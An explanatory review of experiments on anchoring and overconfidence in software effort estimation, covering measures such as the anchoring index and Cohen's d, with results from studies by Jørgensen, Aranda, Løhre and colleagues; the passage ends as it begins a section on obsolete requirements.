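# Anchoring and overconfidence in software engineering judgement: what experiments establish

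## What are anchoring and overconfidence, and how are they measured?

Anchoring is the influence of a number or a first idea on a later judgement, even when the number is irrelevant. Overconfidence is being more certain, or rating one's own performance more highly, than the results justify. Psychologists described both in the general population, and since the late 1990s researchers have also looked for them in people who build software, studying students and working professionals. Much of this work concerns effort estimates, which are forecasts of the most likely number of work-hours a piece of software will need.

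### Effort estimates and what depends on them

Most research on estimation has gone into formal models, which calculate effort from project data. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, point out that human experts have had less attention. Yet companies rely heavily on those experts. One reason, according to Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, is that the models often need information that software projects do not have.

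Judgement-based estimation can be quite informal. *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) examined three industrial projects in which the project leader typically asked developers how many hours their own tasks would take, along with a minimum and a maximum. The leader then changed any figures that looked unrealistic. Some teams use planning poker, in which members estimate a task separately and show their numbers at the same time, so that nobody hears a colleague's figure first.

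Underestimating work can cause harm both before a project starts and while it is under way. When several companies bid for a contract, the client may choose the most competitive bid over the most realistic one, so a company that has underestimated the work wins. Economists call this the winner's curse. One paper in the review by Mohanani and colleagues describes managers who settle on too short a completion time during a project and therefore overrate their team's productivity. Developers feel pressed to catch up, the managers add people, and the project still overruns its budget and schedule.

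The uncertainty around an estimate matters too. A manager who expects a project to take 10,000 hours, and is nearly sure it will take between 9,500 and 10,500, will set aside a small reserve. If the realistic range is 7,000 to 16,000 hours, that reserve is far too small, even though 10,000 may still be the best single guess.

### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. People estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. On the question about African countries, the median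 estimate was 25% for groups that started from 10 and 45% for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

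In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman describe anchoring as a source of unwarranted optimism about deadlines. A project finishes on time only if every step goes well. Seven steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 48% chance of all succeeding, but people who start from the 90% tend to give an overall estimate that is too close to it.

Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, separate three meanings of "anchoring": the procedure (showing people an uninformative number), the result (their answers end up too close to it) and the mental process that produces the result. Experiments measure the result, but psychologists still dispute which process produces it.

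Chapman and Johnson give two reasons for using a number that plainly carries no information. First, it can be reasonable to be influenced by an informative number, as when a developer starts from ten hours because a competent project leader said the task should take about that long. Second, participants may assume that an experimenter would not mention a number unless it mattered. Taking the number from a wheel of fortune avoids both problems. A customer's guess at the hours is closer to what people in software encounter at work, but it avoids these problems less fully.

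*Judgment under Uncertainty* made the wheel-of-fortune experiment famous, but random numbers may be weak anchors. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) covering 2,601 effects, found a large average effect that stayed large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. For anchors drawn from random numbers, though, the evidence pointed to reduced or even null effects, so the wheel experiment illustrates anchoring well but is a poor guide to its usual size.

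### Three kinds of overconfidence, and optimism

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, set apart with the example of a quiz:

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes that five of ten answers were right when only three were.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
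- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that, on questions of this type, fewer than half contain the answer.

A person can make one of these errors without the others, and on hard tasks people often overestimate their own score while ranking themselves too low. Moore and Healy attribute this to people having imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everybody else's. Their guesses about their own scores are therefore pulled towards what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others' scores are pulled further. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores two. A participant might guess three for herself and four for the rest, which means she has overestimated her score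 and underplaced herself. On easy tasks the pattern reverses, and people often underestimate their own score while ranking themselves too high.

This makes it risky to infer one kind of overconfidence from another. It is also a problem for the most common way to measure overconfidence, which is to ask people how sure they are that a particular answer is right. Someone who is too sure has both overestimated her performance on that item and trusted her knowledge too much, and researchers cannot separate the two from a single percentage. The same is true when a programmer says she is 95% sure that a function works.

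Optimism is a tendency to predict better outcomes than those that occur, for example by estimating too few work-hours. It describes the direction in which the best guess misses. Moore and Healy discuss misjudged completion times together with overestimation, so the distinction between optimism and overestimation is partly a matter of convention. Optimism is more clearly distinct from overprecision, as an example with two hypothetical estimators shows. Both estimate ten similar tasks and name 100 hours as the most likely effort for each.

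The optimistic estimator adds that she is 90% sure of needing between 60 and 160 hours. Most of the tasks take about 140 hours, and nine of the ten fall within her range. Her 90% confidence is therefore accurate, even though her best guess is much too low.

The overprecise estimator is 90% sure that each of his ten tasks will take between 95 and 105 hours. They take between 70 and 130 hours, and only two fall inside his range. The average is exactly 100 hours, so his estimates aren't optimistic, but his range is far too narrow for 90% certainty.

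To detect the first pattern, Jørgensen and colleagues subtract the midpoint of the range from the actual effort and divide the result by the width of the range. For a 140-hour task, the optimistic estimator gets (140 − 110) ÷ 100 = 0.3, where 0 is the middle of the range and 0.5 is its upper end. A median well above zero, together with the right share of successful ranges, indicates optimism without overprecision. Published work does not always distinguish optimism from overprecision. Mohanani and colleagues, for instance, classify a finding about students' far too narrow ranges as "optimism bias".

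### The measures

Five formulas recur in the experiments. The last two rows use a prediction interval, which is a minimum and maximum effort given with a confidence level, such as 90%.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index, two anchors | (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor) | Anchors of 120 and 20 hours, medians of 90 and 50: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 |
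| Anchoring index, one anchor and a control group | (median after anchor − control median) ÷ (anchor − control median) | Anchor of 120 hours, medians of 90 and 60: 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 |
| Cohen's d | (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ their common standard deviation | Averages of 90 and 60 hours, standard deviation of 40: 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| Hit rate | prediction intervals that contain the actual effort ÷ all prediction intervals | 13 of 20 intervals: 65% |
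| Relative width | (maximum − minimum) ÷ most likely effort | 60 to 160 hours, most likely 100: 100 ÷ 100 = 1.0 |

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) introduced the anchoring index. Jacowitz and Kahneman had a separate group answer the questions without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for the other participants, so the anchors were off-centre but not absurd. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

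Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean anchoring index of 0.49. *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment with 13,000 predictions, found 0.61 and attributed the higher figure to its anchors, which usually gave people information about past values of the quantity they were predicting. Part of the 0.61 may therefore reflect a reasonable use of evidence.

The version with a control group can show whether one anchor has a stronger effect than the other. In the table's example, the median estimate without an anchor is 60 hours. The high anchor of 120 moves the median to 90, an index of 0.5. The low anchor of 20 moves it only to 50, an index of (50 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60) = 0.25. The two-anchor version gives a single index of 0.4, which doesn't show that the high anchor's index is twice the low anchor's.

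Measuring an anchor's effect requires a real control group. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no control estimates and used an official disease figure instead, so its measure mixes the anchor's effect with any general tendency to guess too high or too low.

An extreme anchor can also produce a low index even when it affected people's estimates. If the high anchor in the example were 2,020 hours and the medians stayed at 90 and 50, the index would fall from 0.4 to 0.02, although the estimates would be just as far apart as before.

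Cohen's d avoids this because the size of the anchor does not enter the formula. It divides the difference between two groups' means by the standard deviation within the groups, so researchers can compare a study of work-hours with a study of prices. Shepperd and colleagues class values from 0.8 to 1.3 as large to very large. The average effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* was 0.825, measured with Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. The weakness of d is that it depends on the spread within groups, so a 30-hour difference gives 0.75 when the standard deviation is 40 hours and 1.5 when it is 20. Software estimates also tend to include a few very large values that inflate the standard deviation, so Shepperd and colleagues calculate a version of d that gives extreme values less weight.

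Hit rate and relative width should be considered together, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 90% by answering "between 1 and 10,000 hours" every time, and no project manager could plan with such an interval. If two developers have the same hit rate, the one who gives narrower intervals provides more useful estimates.

### What each design can show

Researchers can measure anchoring without knowing the correct answer. They randomly assign people to see a high or a low anchor and give everyone the same task. If the anchor had no effect, the two groups' average estimates would differ only by chance, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the anchor. Shepperd and colleagues could therefore study programmers' estimates of their own productivity without knowing how productive any of them were. However, this design cannot show whether an anchor made the estimates worse. If the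 task in the table's example takes 95 hours, the people who saw the high anchor came closer to the truth than the people who saw none.

Overconfidence is harder to establish than anchoring, because estimates have to be compared with actual outcomes. For effort estimates, that means finishing many tasks and logging the hours, since a single miss doesn't show that an estimator's 90% intervals are too narrow. Even ten tasks are few, because an estimator with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will still miss on three or more of ten independent tasks about 7% of the time. Teams can also distort the result by dropping features or hurrying to stay within a range, which raises the hit rate without improving anyone's judgement.

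Few software projects keep the records needed to compare estimates with outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues examined more than 100 projects in six organisations and found that about 30% had minimum and maximum values for individual activities. Only three had logged actual effort under the same breakdown of the work, and their data needed some rearranging. Overplacement can sometimes be detected in a group without outcome data, because if most members rate themselves above the group's median, some of them must be wrong.

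### How much research there is

The review by Mohanani and colleagues, the best guide to the amount of research up to 2016, found 65 papers on cognitive biases in software engineering, published from 1990 onwards and covering 37 biases. Anchoring was the most studied, with 26 papers, followed by confirmation bias (paying more attention to information that fits what one already believes) with 23 and overconfidence with 16. Fifteen of the 16 overconfidence papers concerned project management, whereas the anchoring papers were spread over management, design and programming.

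These counts overstate the number of anchoring experiments. Across all biases, only 47 of the 65 papers analysed their own data, and 30 used experiments. Several of the 26 also use "anchoring" in a wider sense that does not involve numbers, such as when developers reuse an old database query that does not suit the new situation.

However, 65 is probably too low as a count of all relevant research. The main search looked for the phrase "cognitive bias", and the reviewers then found 16 more papers by checking reference lists. Fourteen of those never use the phrase and name only the particular bias they study.

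## How far does a stated number shift an estimate in controlled experiments?

Four sets of experiments have measured how far a stated number shifts the estimates of software developers and computer science students. In each, participants worked on the same task after seeing different numbers or no number. The gaps between groups were large. In a study of 23 people, the average estimate after a high number was 2.6 times the average after a low one, and in a study of 374 developers the median was 6.7 times as high.

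### A customer's expectation

Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004), in *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, studied how knowing the number of hours a customer expects affects developers' estimates. Jørgensen's 2008 talk, *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, reviews several such experiments and gives the instructions and results.

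Software professionals at an estimation seminar read a requirements specification and estimated the work-hours required. One group also read that the customer believed "1000 work-hours is a reasonable effort estimate for the specified system". A second group read the same sentence with 50 in place of 1000, and a control group read nothing about the customer's expectation.

Both anchored groups then read a disclaimer that the customer knew very little about how much work the specification implied, with the instruction "you shall not let the customer's expectations impact your estimate". Their job was to give a realistic estimate for a system that met the requirements and had sufficient quality.

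The group that saw 1,000 hours estimated 555 work-hours on average, compared with 456 for the control group and 99 for the group that saw 50 hours. Nobody thought the customer's figure had influenced them much, and most said it had not influenced them at all. Their denials are understandable, because each participant saw only one version and could not compare their estimate with the one they would have given otherwise.

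A developer might reasonably take an expectation of 50 hours as a request for a small, cheap system, and a lower estimate would then not be an error. The demand for sufficient quality discourages that reading but doesn't rule it out. The experiment had no group with a knowledgeable customer, so it doesn't show how much the disclaimer weakened the anchor, only that it was far from enough to cancel it.

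The talk reports averages without group sizes or standard deviations, so readers can't calculate Cohen's d or tell whether a few very large estimates raised the control group's average. Jørgensen treats experiments in artificial settings mainly as proof that an effect exists, and he found that a low customer expectation had a smaller effect when he hired 46 companies.

### A manager with no software experience

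In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Aranda (2005) gave the number in a more tentative remark. Steve Easterbrook supervised the thesis and co-wrote the conference paper that followed.

Eighteen of the 23 participants were graduate students in computer science and five worked in the software industry. Thirteen said they had helped to estimate real projects, mostly small ones, while the other ten knew estimation only from courses or reading. Participants received a ten-page description of a system that would process, analyse and report foreign trade statistics for a fictional agency, and three more pages about the client and the development team. Aranda chose foreign trade because none of the participants was likely to know the field. Participants worked alone, with any technique or tool they liked, and most needed between one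 and two hours. They estimated the project's duration in whole months, not the work-hours it would require.

The anchor was one sentence in a box of quotations from a middle manager at the client. In two of the three versions, the manager admitted having no experience with software projects, then said "I guess this will take about 2 months to finish", or the same with 20 months. The manager added that the guess might be wrong and that the agency would wait for the estimator's calculations. In the control version, the manager declined to guess. Aranda assigned participants so that each group would have a similar share of experienced people, but cancellations left the groups unequal in size.

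| Manager's remark | People | Mean (months) | Median | Standard deviation | Mean of experienced participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 | 6.8 | 6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| No number | 6 | 8.3 | 7 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| 20 months | 8 | 17.4 | 16 | 5.6 | 17.8 |

The 20-month group differed from the 2-month group (p < 0.001) and from the control group (p < 0.01). Aranda's test statistic and group sizes imply a Cohen's d of about 2.1 between the two anchored groups. This is a very large effect, but with only 17 people the true value could easily be half that.

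The 2-month group did not differ significantly from the control group. Some later summaries omit this result. Shepperd and colleagues, for instance, write that the two-month figure strongly affected the developers, but the thesis found a clear effect only for 20 months.

Aranda offers three explanations. People may give optimistic estimates even without an anchor, so a low anchor changes little. Two months may have been the wrong low anchor. Or the groups may have been too small, which is certainly a problem. With nine people in one group and six in the other, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d were at least about 1.6.

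Experience did not visibly reduce anchoring. Psychologists had found weaker anchoring among knowledgeable people in another field, so Aranda repeated the analysis with only the participants who had estimated real projects. The gap between the high and low groups was 10.0 months among these participants and 10.6 months among all participants. Because the smaller analysis had only thirteen people across three groups, it cannot rule out a moderate benefit from experience. Aranda also relied on participants' own reports of their experience.

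The participants also stated by what percentage their estimate might be off, and the average answer was 26%. These margins were mostly too narrow for the two groups' ranges to overlap, as they might have if people had sensed that their estimates were unreliable. The upper limits in the 2-month group averaged 8.7 months, while the lower limits in the 20-month group averaged 12.8 months.

It is less clear whether using a formal model reduces the effect of an anchor. The sixteen participants who relied mainly on judgement gave average estimates of 5.1 months after the low anchor and 15.4 after the high one. The seven who relied mainly on a formula averaged 12.5 and 20.7 months. Estimates were higher after the high anchor in both groups, but seven people are too few to establish an effect among formula users or to show that models weaken it.

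### A question about ten hours, or a thousand

Løhre and Jørgensen (2016), in *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, reported experiments with 381 professional software developers in which the anchors were phrased as questions.

Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of the tasks. In the first, developers estimated the work on a searchable, web-based library system. One group first said whether the work would take less than ten hours, and then estimated about 30 hours. The control group estimated about 60 hours without answering that question first.

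The second task was a web application that displayed various types of information on maps. One group first considered how likely it was that the work would take less than 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person. Nearly everyone thought 1,000 hours would be enough. The group's estimates then averaged 160 hours, compared with 40 in the control group. *Erik Løhre successfully defended his PhD*, a notice from Simula, the research laboratory where he worked, calls the 1,000-hour value "absurdly high" and reports anchored estimates of more than 150 hours.

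These developers did not accept the anchor as an answer. Those who saw 1,000 hours estimated less than a sixth of that, and those who saw ten hours estimated three times that. The anchors still changed the estimates by factors of four and two, so a number can evidently influence people who reject it.

The figure here did not come from a customer or manager, so the estimators had no particular person to please by moving towards it. They may still have taken the question as a hint that the job was larger than it looked, since few people would ask about 1,000 hours if the work took a week.

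### Lines of code per hour

In another experiment, reported in *Software Development Estimation Biases* (2012), Jørgensen and Grimstad asked developers about work that was already finished. They hired 374 developers from twelve outsourcing companies in India, Nepal, Vietnam, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, and paid the companies their normal hourly rates. The developers had an average of 39 months' experience, and at least one of the two researchers was in the room throughout.

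Each developer recalled the last project they had completed. A random half said whether they had written "more or less than 1 Line of Code per work-hours", and the others answered the same question about 200 lines. On the next page, everyone estimated how many lines they had written per hour, counting time spent on programming and unit testing but not on system or acceptance testing.

The median estimate was 15 lines an hour after the low anchor and 100 after the high one, a ratio of 6.7. The high anchor, 200 lines an hour, is equivalent to writing one line every 18 seconds throughout a whole project, including testing.

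The effect was about equally strong in every subgroup. Developers with at least 35 months' experience gave medians of 15 and 100, and those with less gave 11 and 100. Managers gave 11 and 90. The gap was widest in India (25 and 150) and narrowest in Romania (10 and 70), but it was large in all six countries. This is much better evidence on experience than Aranda's, because each experience group had more than 180 people. But most of them were early in their careers, with a mean age of 26, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with decades of practice.

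Shepperd and colleagues later analysed 292 developers from this work, none of them from India, together with 118 who had first attended a workshop about biases. Among all 410, the high anchor raised the average answer by 60.5 lines an hour (95% confidence interval 51.6 to 69.4), a d of about 1.2. This average is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest fifth and the lowest fifth of the answers.

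That figure probably understates the effect on people without training, because the workshop reduced the influence of the high anchor. For the 170 untrained developers in Poland, Romania and Ukraine, the medians were 10 and 100 lines an hour and the ordinary means were 19 and 93. Dividing the difference between those means by the spread within the groups gives a d of about 1.7.

Jørgensen and Grimstad had reported a d of only 0.7 for the original 374. They calculated it on the logarithms of the answers, which brought the distribution close to normal. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 10 lines counts as much as the step from 10 to 100, so disagreement among people with low answers adds far more to the spread than it would on the original scale. The size of d also depends on which standard deviation is used. The value of 1.2 matches 60.5 divided by 51.0, the trimmed standard deviation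 of all 410 estimates. A spread taken across both groups includes the gap that the anchors created, which makes d smaller. The values of 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7 all come from one question put to largely the same people, and all three are defensible.

Shepperd and colleagues consider their question about lines of code realistic because developers were judging their own work, whereas earlier studies often gave students unfamiliar tasks. But few developers seem to think in these units. Aranda cites a survey of estimators in which only 22% used the size of the program to arrive at their estimate. The answers in the pooled data also look like rough guesses, since 41 people answered 10 lines an hour, two answered 11 and nobody answered 9. Developers may not have counted the lines they wrote, and people who do not know the answer have more reason to rely on a number they are given. The experiment may therefore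 show a larger effect than a question about hours would have.

### One result as a ratio, a percentage and an index

The customer experiment had a low-anchor group, a high-anchor group and a control group, so each can be compared with the other two. The average estimate was 99 hours after the low anchor, 456 with no anchor and 555 after the high anchor.

As a ratio, the high group's average was 555 ÷ 99 = 5.6 times the low group's. As percentages of the control group's average, the high anchor raised the estimates by 22% and the low anchor cut them by 78%. The anchoring index for the two anchors, calculated here from averages because the medians are missing, is (555 − 99) ÷ (1,000 − 50) = 456 ÷ 950, or 0.48. (The 456 in that fraction is the difference between the two anchored groups. It equals the control average by coincidence.)

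Any one of these figures would mislead a reader who saw it alone. From the ratio of 5.6, a reader might conclude that the customer more or less dictated the estimates. From the 22% increase, they might conclude that a project's reserve could absorb the effect. From the 0.48, they might conclude that the anchoring effect was ordinary, since Jacowitz and Kahneman found 0.49 in their original study.

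The figures differ because each uses a different comparison. The ratio compares the two anchored groups. It leaves out the control group, so it can't show that nearly all of the movement was downwards, and it doesn't account for the high anchor being twenty times the low one. A percentage depends on its base. The same gap puts the high group's average 461% above the low group's, or the low group's 82% below the high group's. The index depends on the anchors the researchers chose, and it gives the difference between 10 and 11 hours the same weight as the difference between 1,000 and 1,001.

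The percentage is the most useful measure for a project manager who wants to know what a careless remark could do to a budget, provided that there is a control group. The index is better for measuring how strongly people followed the number. The productivity experiment had no control group, so it yields only the measures that compare two anchors, a ratio of 6.7 and an index of (100 − 15) ÷ (200 − 1) = 0.43. Aranda's means give a ratio of 2.6 and an index of 0.59. Aranda's anchors therefore had the weakest effect of the three by the ratio but the strongest by the index.

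### Why low and high anchors act unequally

The other comparisons have a control group, so low and high anchors can be examined separately. The table uses the version of the index for one anchor and a control group. The table's last column calculates this index in doublings and halvings instead of hours or months. In the library task, for example, the estimate fell from 60 hours to 30, which is one halving. Reaching the 10-hour anchor would have taken about 2.6 halvings, so the estimate moved 1 ÷ 2.6 = 0.39 of the way.

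| Task and anchor | Estimate without anchor | Estimate with anchor | Change | Anchoring index | Index in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, 50 hours | 456 | 99 | −78% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Customer, 1,000 hours | 456 | 555 | +22% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Manager, 2 months | 8.3 | 6.8 | −18% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Manager, 20 months | 8.3 | 17.4 | +110% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Library system, 10 hours | 60 | 30 | −50% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
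| Map application, 1,000 hours | 40 | 160 | +300% | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Part of the inequality is arithmetic. An estimate cannot fall below zero, so a low anchor can reduce it by at most 100%, while a high anchor can raise it by any amount. The floor at zero also limits how far below the estimate a low anchor can be. Ten hours is only 50 below the library estimate of 60, but 1,000 hours is 960 above the map estimate of 40. A 30-hour shift therefore gives a high index for the library estimate, while a 120-hour shift gives a low one for the map estimate.

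Measuring in doublings removes this problem. On that scale, the anchors of ten and 1,000 hours in Løhre's two tasks had nearly equal effects, each pulling the estimates about 40% of the way. The high anchor would look much stronger if judged only by percentages, and the low anchor would look much stronger if judged only by the ordinary index.

In one of the other two experiments, the customer's low figure shifted estimates much more than the high one on either version of the index. In Aranda's experiment, the high figure had a much larger effect. No general rule that developers are more open to low numbers, or to high ones, fits both results.

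One possible explanation is that the two control groups started from different places. If Aranda is right that people without an anchor were already optimistic, a suggestion of two months mostly matched what they wanted to believe, whereas 20 months made them reconsider. In the customer experiment, the control group's average was high, at nearly half the high anchor. A few very large estimates could have raised it that far. If so, comparing means would make the low anchor's effect look larger, and the high anchor's smaller, than comparing medians would. Outliers are a less likely explanation for Aranda's result, since the medians there show the same pattern as the means.

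Chance may also have affected the result, because Aranda's comparison depends on a control group of six people. Two or three different volunteers could have moved that group's average by a month or more. A better test would use groups as large as those of Jørgensen and Grimstad, and several low and high anchors at matching ratios to the control estimate, such as half and double.

### Which group was closer to the truth?

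None of these experiments can answer that, because the accounts of them give no actual effort, duration or productivity to compare with the estimates.

Løhre told Science Norway that the developers who had not seen the ten-hour question were probably closer to the truth. That is a sensible guess, given how often software work takes longer than planned, but the experiment did not show it. If developers without an anchor usually estimate too few hours, a high anchor could bring them closer to the actual effort. But Løhre advises against using high anchors to correct optimism, because people who follow the number too closely can overestimate.

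The experiments support a conclusion about groups. Jørgensen and Grimstad point out that it makes no sense to call an individual developer biased when nobody knows how much effort that developer would need. But if one group's estimates are systematically lower than another's for the same work, and the groups differ only in an uninformative remark, the remark must have biased at least one of them. In the customer experiment, two groups' estimates for the same specification averaged 99 and 555 hours, which cannot both be realistic.

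## What besides a stated number shifts an estimate, and why?

Estimates also shift when nobody has suggested an answer. The form of the question, the task an estimator has just dealt with and the amount of text in a specification have all changed estimates of the same work, sometimes by a factor of two. These experiments also help to explain anchoring, because in some of them estimates changed without a speaker who could hint at an answer. Those changes can't be explained by the account that people follow a number because they take it as a hint from the speaker.

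### Asking what fits into a week

Developers are usually asked how many hours a project will take, but teams that deliver software in short cycles are often asked how much they can finish in a week. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik tested both requests on 54 developers, designers and managers at a web-development company. They randomly assigned participants to two groups, which received the same requirements. One group estimated the hours for the whole system. The other first estimated how many requirements the company could deliver in the first week of work, about 30 work-hours, and then estimated the hours for the rest.

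With the 30 hours added back, the two groups' totals should match. The median was 220 hours with the usual question and 85 with the alternative (p < 0.001). People who started from the first week allowed about 10 hours per requirement for that week and 13 for the rest, while those asked the usual question allowed about 28. Nobody built the system, but 46 companies had earlier estimated almost the same specification, with a median of 190 hours, so 85 was probably too low.

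When Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik repeated the experiment with other professionals, the medians were 200 hours (35 people) and 120 hours (19 people). The difference was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.19).

They then tested whether the length of the time slot mattered, using students and tasks outside software. Thirty-six students on a philosophy course estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages of a book by hand. The median estimate was 270 minutes among those first asked how many pages the friend could copy in half an hour, and 420 minutes among those first asked the same question about two hours. In a similar experiment, psychology students estimated the time needed to read a long textbook chapter and take notes. Those who first considered two hours gave lower totals than those who first considered five, but the comparison is weak because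 totals in the five-hour group could not fall below five hours.

In the copying task, the time slots differed by 90 minutes and the estimates by 150, giving an anchoring index of about 1.7. The index could not exceed 1 if the estimates were simply pulled towards a number. The students seem to have used the time slot to set a pace and applied it to the rest of the work. They thought the friend could copy four pages in half an hour but only eight in two hours.

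### The task estimated just before

Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, tested whether one estimate influences the next. At a seminar in a Norwegian consultancy, 56 software professionals had about 20 minutes to estimate the work effort for two systems. Half began with a small system for registering seminar participants and half with a large one for managing research studies. Everyone then estimated the same medium-sized system, a web-based library of scientific articles.

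The median estimate for the library was 95 hours among participants who had started with the small system and 195 among those who had started with the large one (p = 0.01, d = 0.68). A repetition with 17 professionals at another company gave 72 and 90 hours, a difference in the same direction but far from significant (p = 0.3). Competence did not clearly protect participants from the effect. In the larger experiment, those who rated their own competence as at least acceptable gave medians of 60 and 125 hours.

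Treating the first estimates as anchors, with medians of 24 and 550 hours, gives an anchoring index of (195 − 95) ÷ (550 − 24) = 0.19. The index for the customer's stated expectation was 0.48, so a previous task may shift an estimate less than a stated number does.

No group estimated the library first, so the experiment can't show whether the small task lowered the estimates or the large one raised them. *Sequence effects in the estimation of software development effort* (Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, 2019) reports that both happen. In one experiment, 104 professionals estimated four large and five small tasks in random order. Estimating a larger task after a smaller one lowered the estimate by 24% on average, and estimating a smaller task after a larger one raised it by 25%. In a separate experiment, 362 professionals estimated three large tasks of similar size, and their second estimates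 were 10% higher than their first. These samples are much bigger than the original one, so a shift of about a quarter is a better guide to the size of the effect than a doubling.

The size of the difference between preceding tasks probably matters. Grimstad and Jørgensen also re-examined data from seven professionals who had estimated six tasks twice, at least a month apart, with a different task preceding each one the second time. When the estimates for the two preceding tasks differed by more than eight hours, the later estimate moved in the expected direction in seven of eight cases. When they differed by less than four hours, it did so in nine of 21 cases, no better than chance.

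### Which task is compared with which

Estimators often compare one system with another, and the direction of the comparison can change the answer. In Jørgensen's *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, 69 developers read specifications for two systems. One had taken more than 200 hours to build and the other less than 20. A random half of the developers estimated how many fewer hours the small system would need than the large one, and their median answer was 40. The others estimated how many more hours the large system would need than the small one, and their median was 80. Both medians were far below the real difference of at least 180 hours.

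The question also affected the estimate for the large system itself, which was 64 hours in the first group and 150 in the second. A follow-up with 45 computer science students, some of whom could win a gift card for accuracy, gave very similar results.

Jørgensen explains the asymmetry with Amos Tversky's theory of feature matching. In this theory, people check whether the reference object shares the features of the object they are judging, and neglect features that only the reference has. A developer who compares a small system with a large one therefore overlooks many of the features that only the large one has.

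The theory also predicts that the second of two similar systems will look bigger, because the first serves as its reference. Thirty-five developers estimated two systems that earlier estimators had put at around 300 hours each, and their estimates were about 70 hours higher for whichever system came second. The effect reversed when 34 other developers, in two groups, estimated one system's size as a percentage of the other's. Each group had a different system as its target, and both judged the target to be smaller, at 78% of the reference in one group and 70% in the other (one-sided p = 0.07). Jørgensen suggests that people expect a question about percentages to have an answer below 100.

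Many teams estimate in story points, which express the size of a task relative to a reference task. Jørgensen trained 62 developers in the method, then gave half of them a small reference task worth 10 points and asked for the size of a larger one. Their median estimate was 23 points, or 2.3 times the reference. The other half used the larger task as the 10-point reference and gave the smaller one 3 points, which makes the larger task 3.3 times as big. The larger task had taken at least three times as much effort as the smaller one, so the small reference task led developers to underestimate the difference.

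### More pages and more words

Jørgensen asked software engineering students to estimate a programming task. One group received the specification on a single page, and the other received the same text spread over seven pages with double spacing, wide margins and larger type. The one-page group estimated 117 work-hours on average and the seven-page group estimated 173, or 48% more, though Jørgensen again gives no group sizes or standard deviations. The effect was much smaller, and perhaps absent, when Jørgensen later hired companies to estimate a real system.

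Real specifications also contain text that has no bearing on the effort, as Grimstad and Jørgensen point out in *The Impact of Irrelevant Information on Estimates of Software Development Effort*. Clients may copy it from older documents or include it for other readers. In an experiment with professionals at an estimation seminar, Jørgensen added material about passwords, the users' desktop applications and the web design of other systems. The average estimate was 39 work-hours with the extra text and 20 without it.

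The 374 developers who answered Jørgensen and Grimstad's question about lines of code also estimated the work for a small program that takes photographs with a web camera. Some first read a long passage about the client, a dating company that needed the photographs for its parties. An experienced developer had confirmed that the passage was irrelevant to the work. The median estimate was 90 hours among those who read the passage and 66 hours among those who didn't (d = 0.4). The effect was smaller than at the seminar, but the sample was much larger.

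In another task, Jørgensen and Grimstad gave developers the same list of requirements for a football club's ticket system and varied only the label for the work. The median estimate was 85 hours among developers who read "minor extension" and 107 hours among those who read "new functionality" (d = 0.3).

More experienced developers were less affected by the irrelevant passage but more affected by the label. The passage raised the median estimate from 75 to 80 hours among developers with at least 35 months' experience, and from 56 to 100 among the rest. The label made a difference of 40 hours to the more experienced group and 8 to the less experienced one.

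### Requirements that nobody will build

Companies often leave abandoned requirements in their lists and mark them as obsolete. In *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?*, Gren and Berntsson Svensson (2021) ran six experiments with 461 people, 359 of them students, to test whether estimators can ignore such entries.

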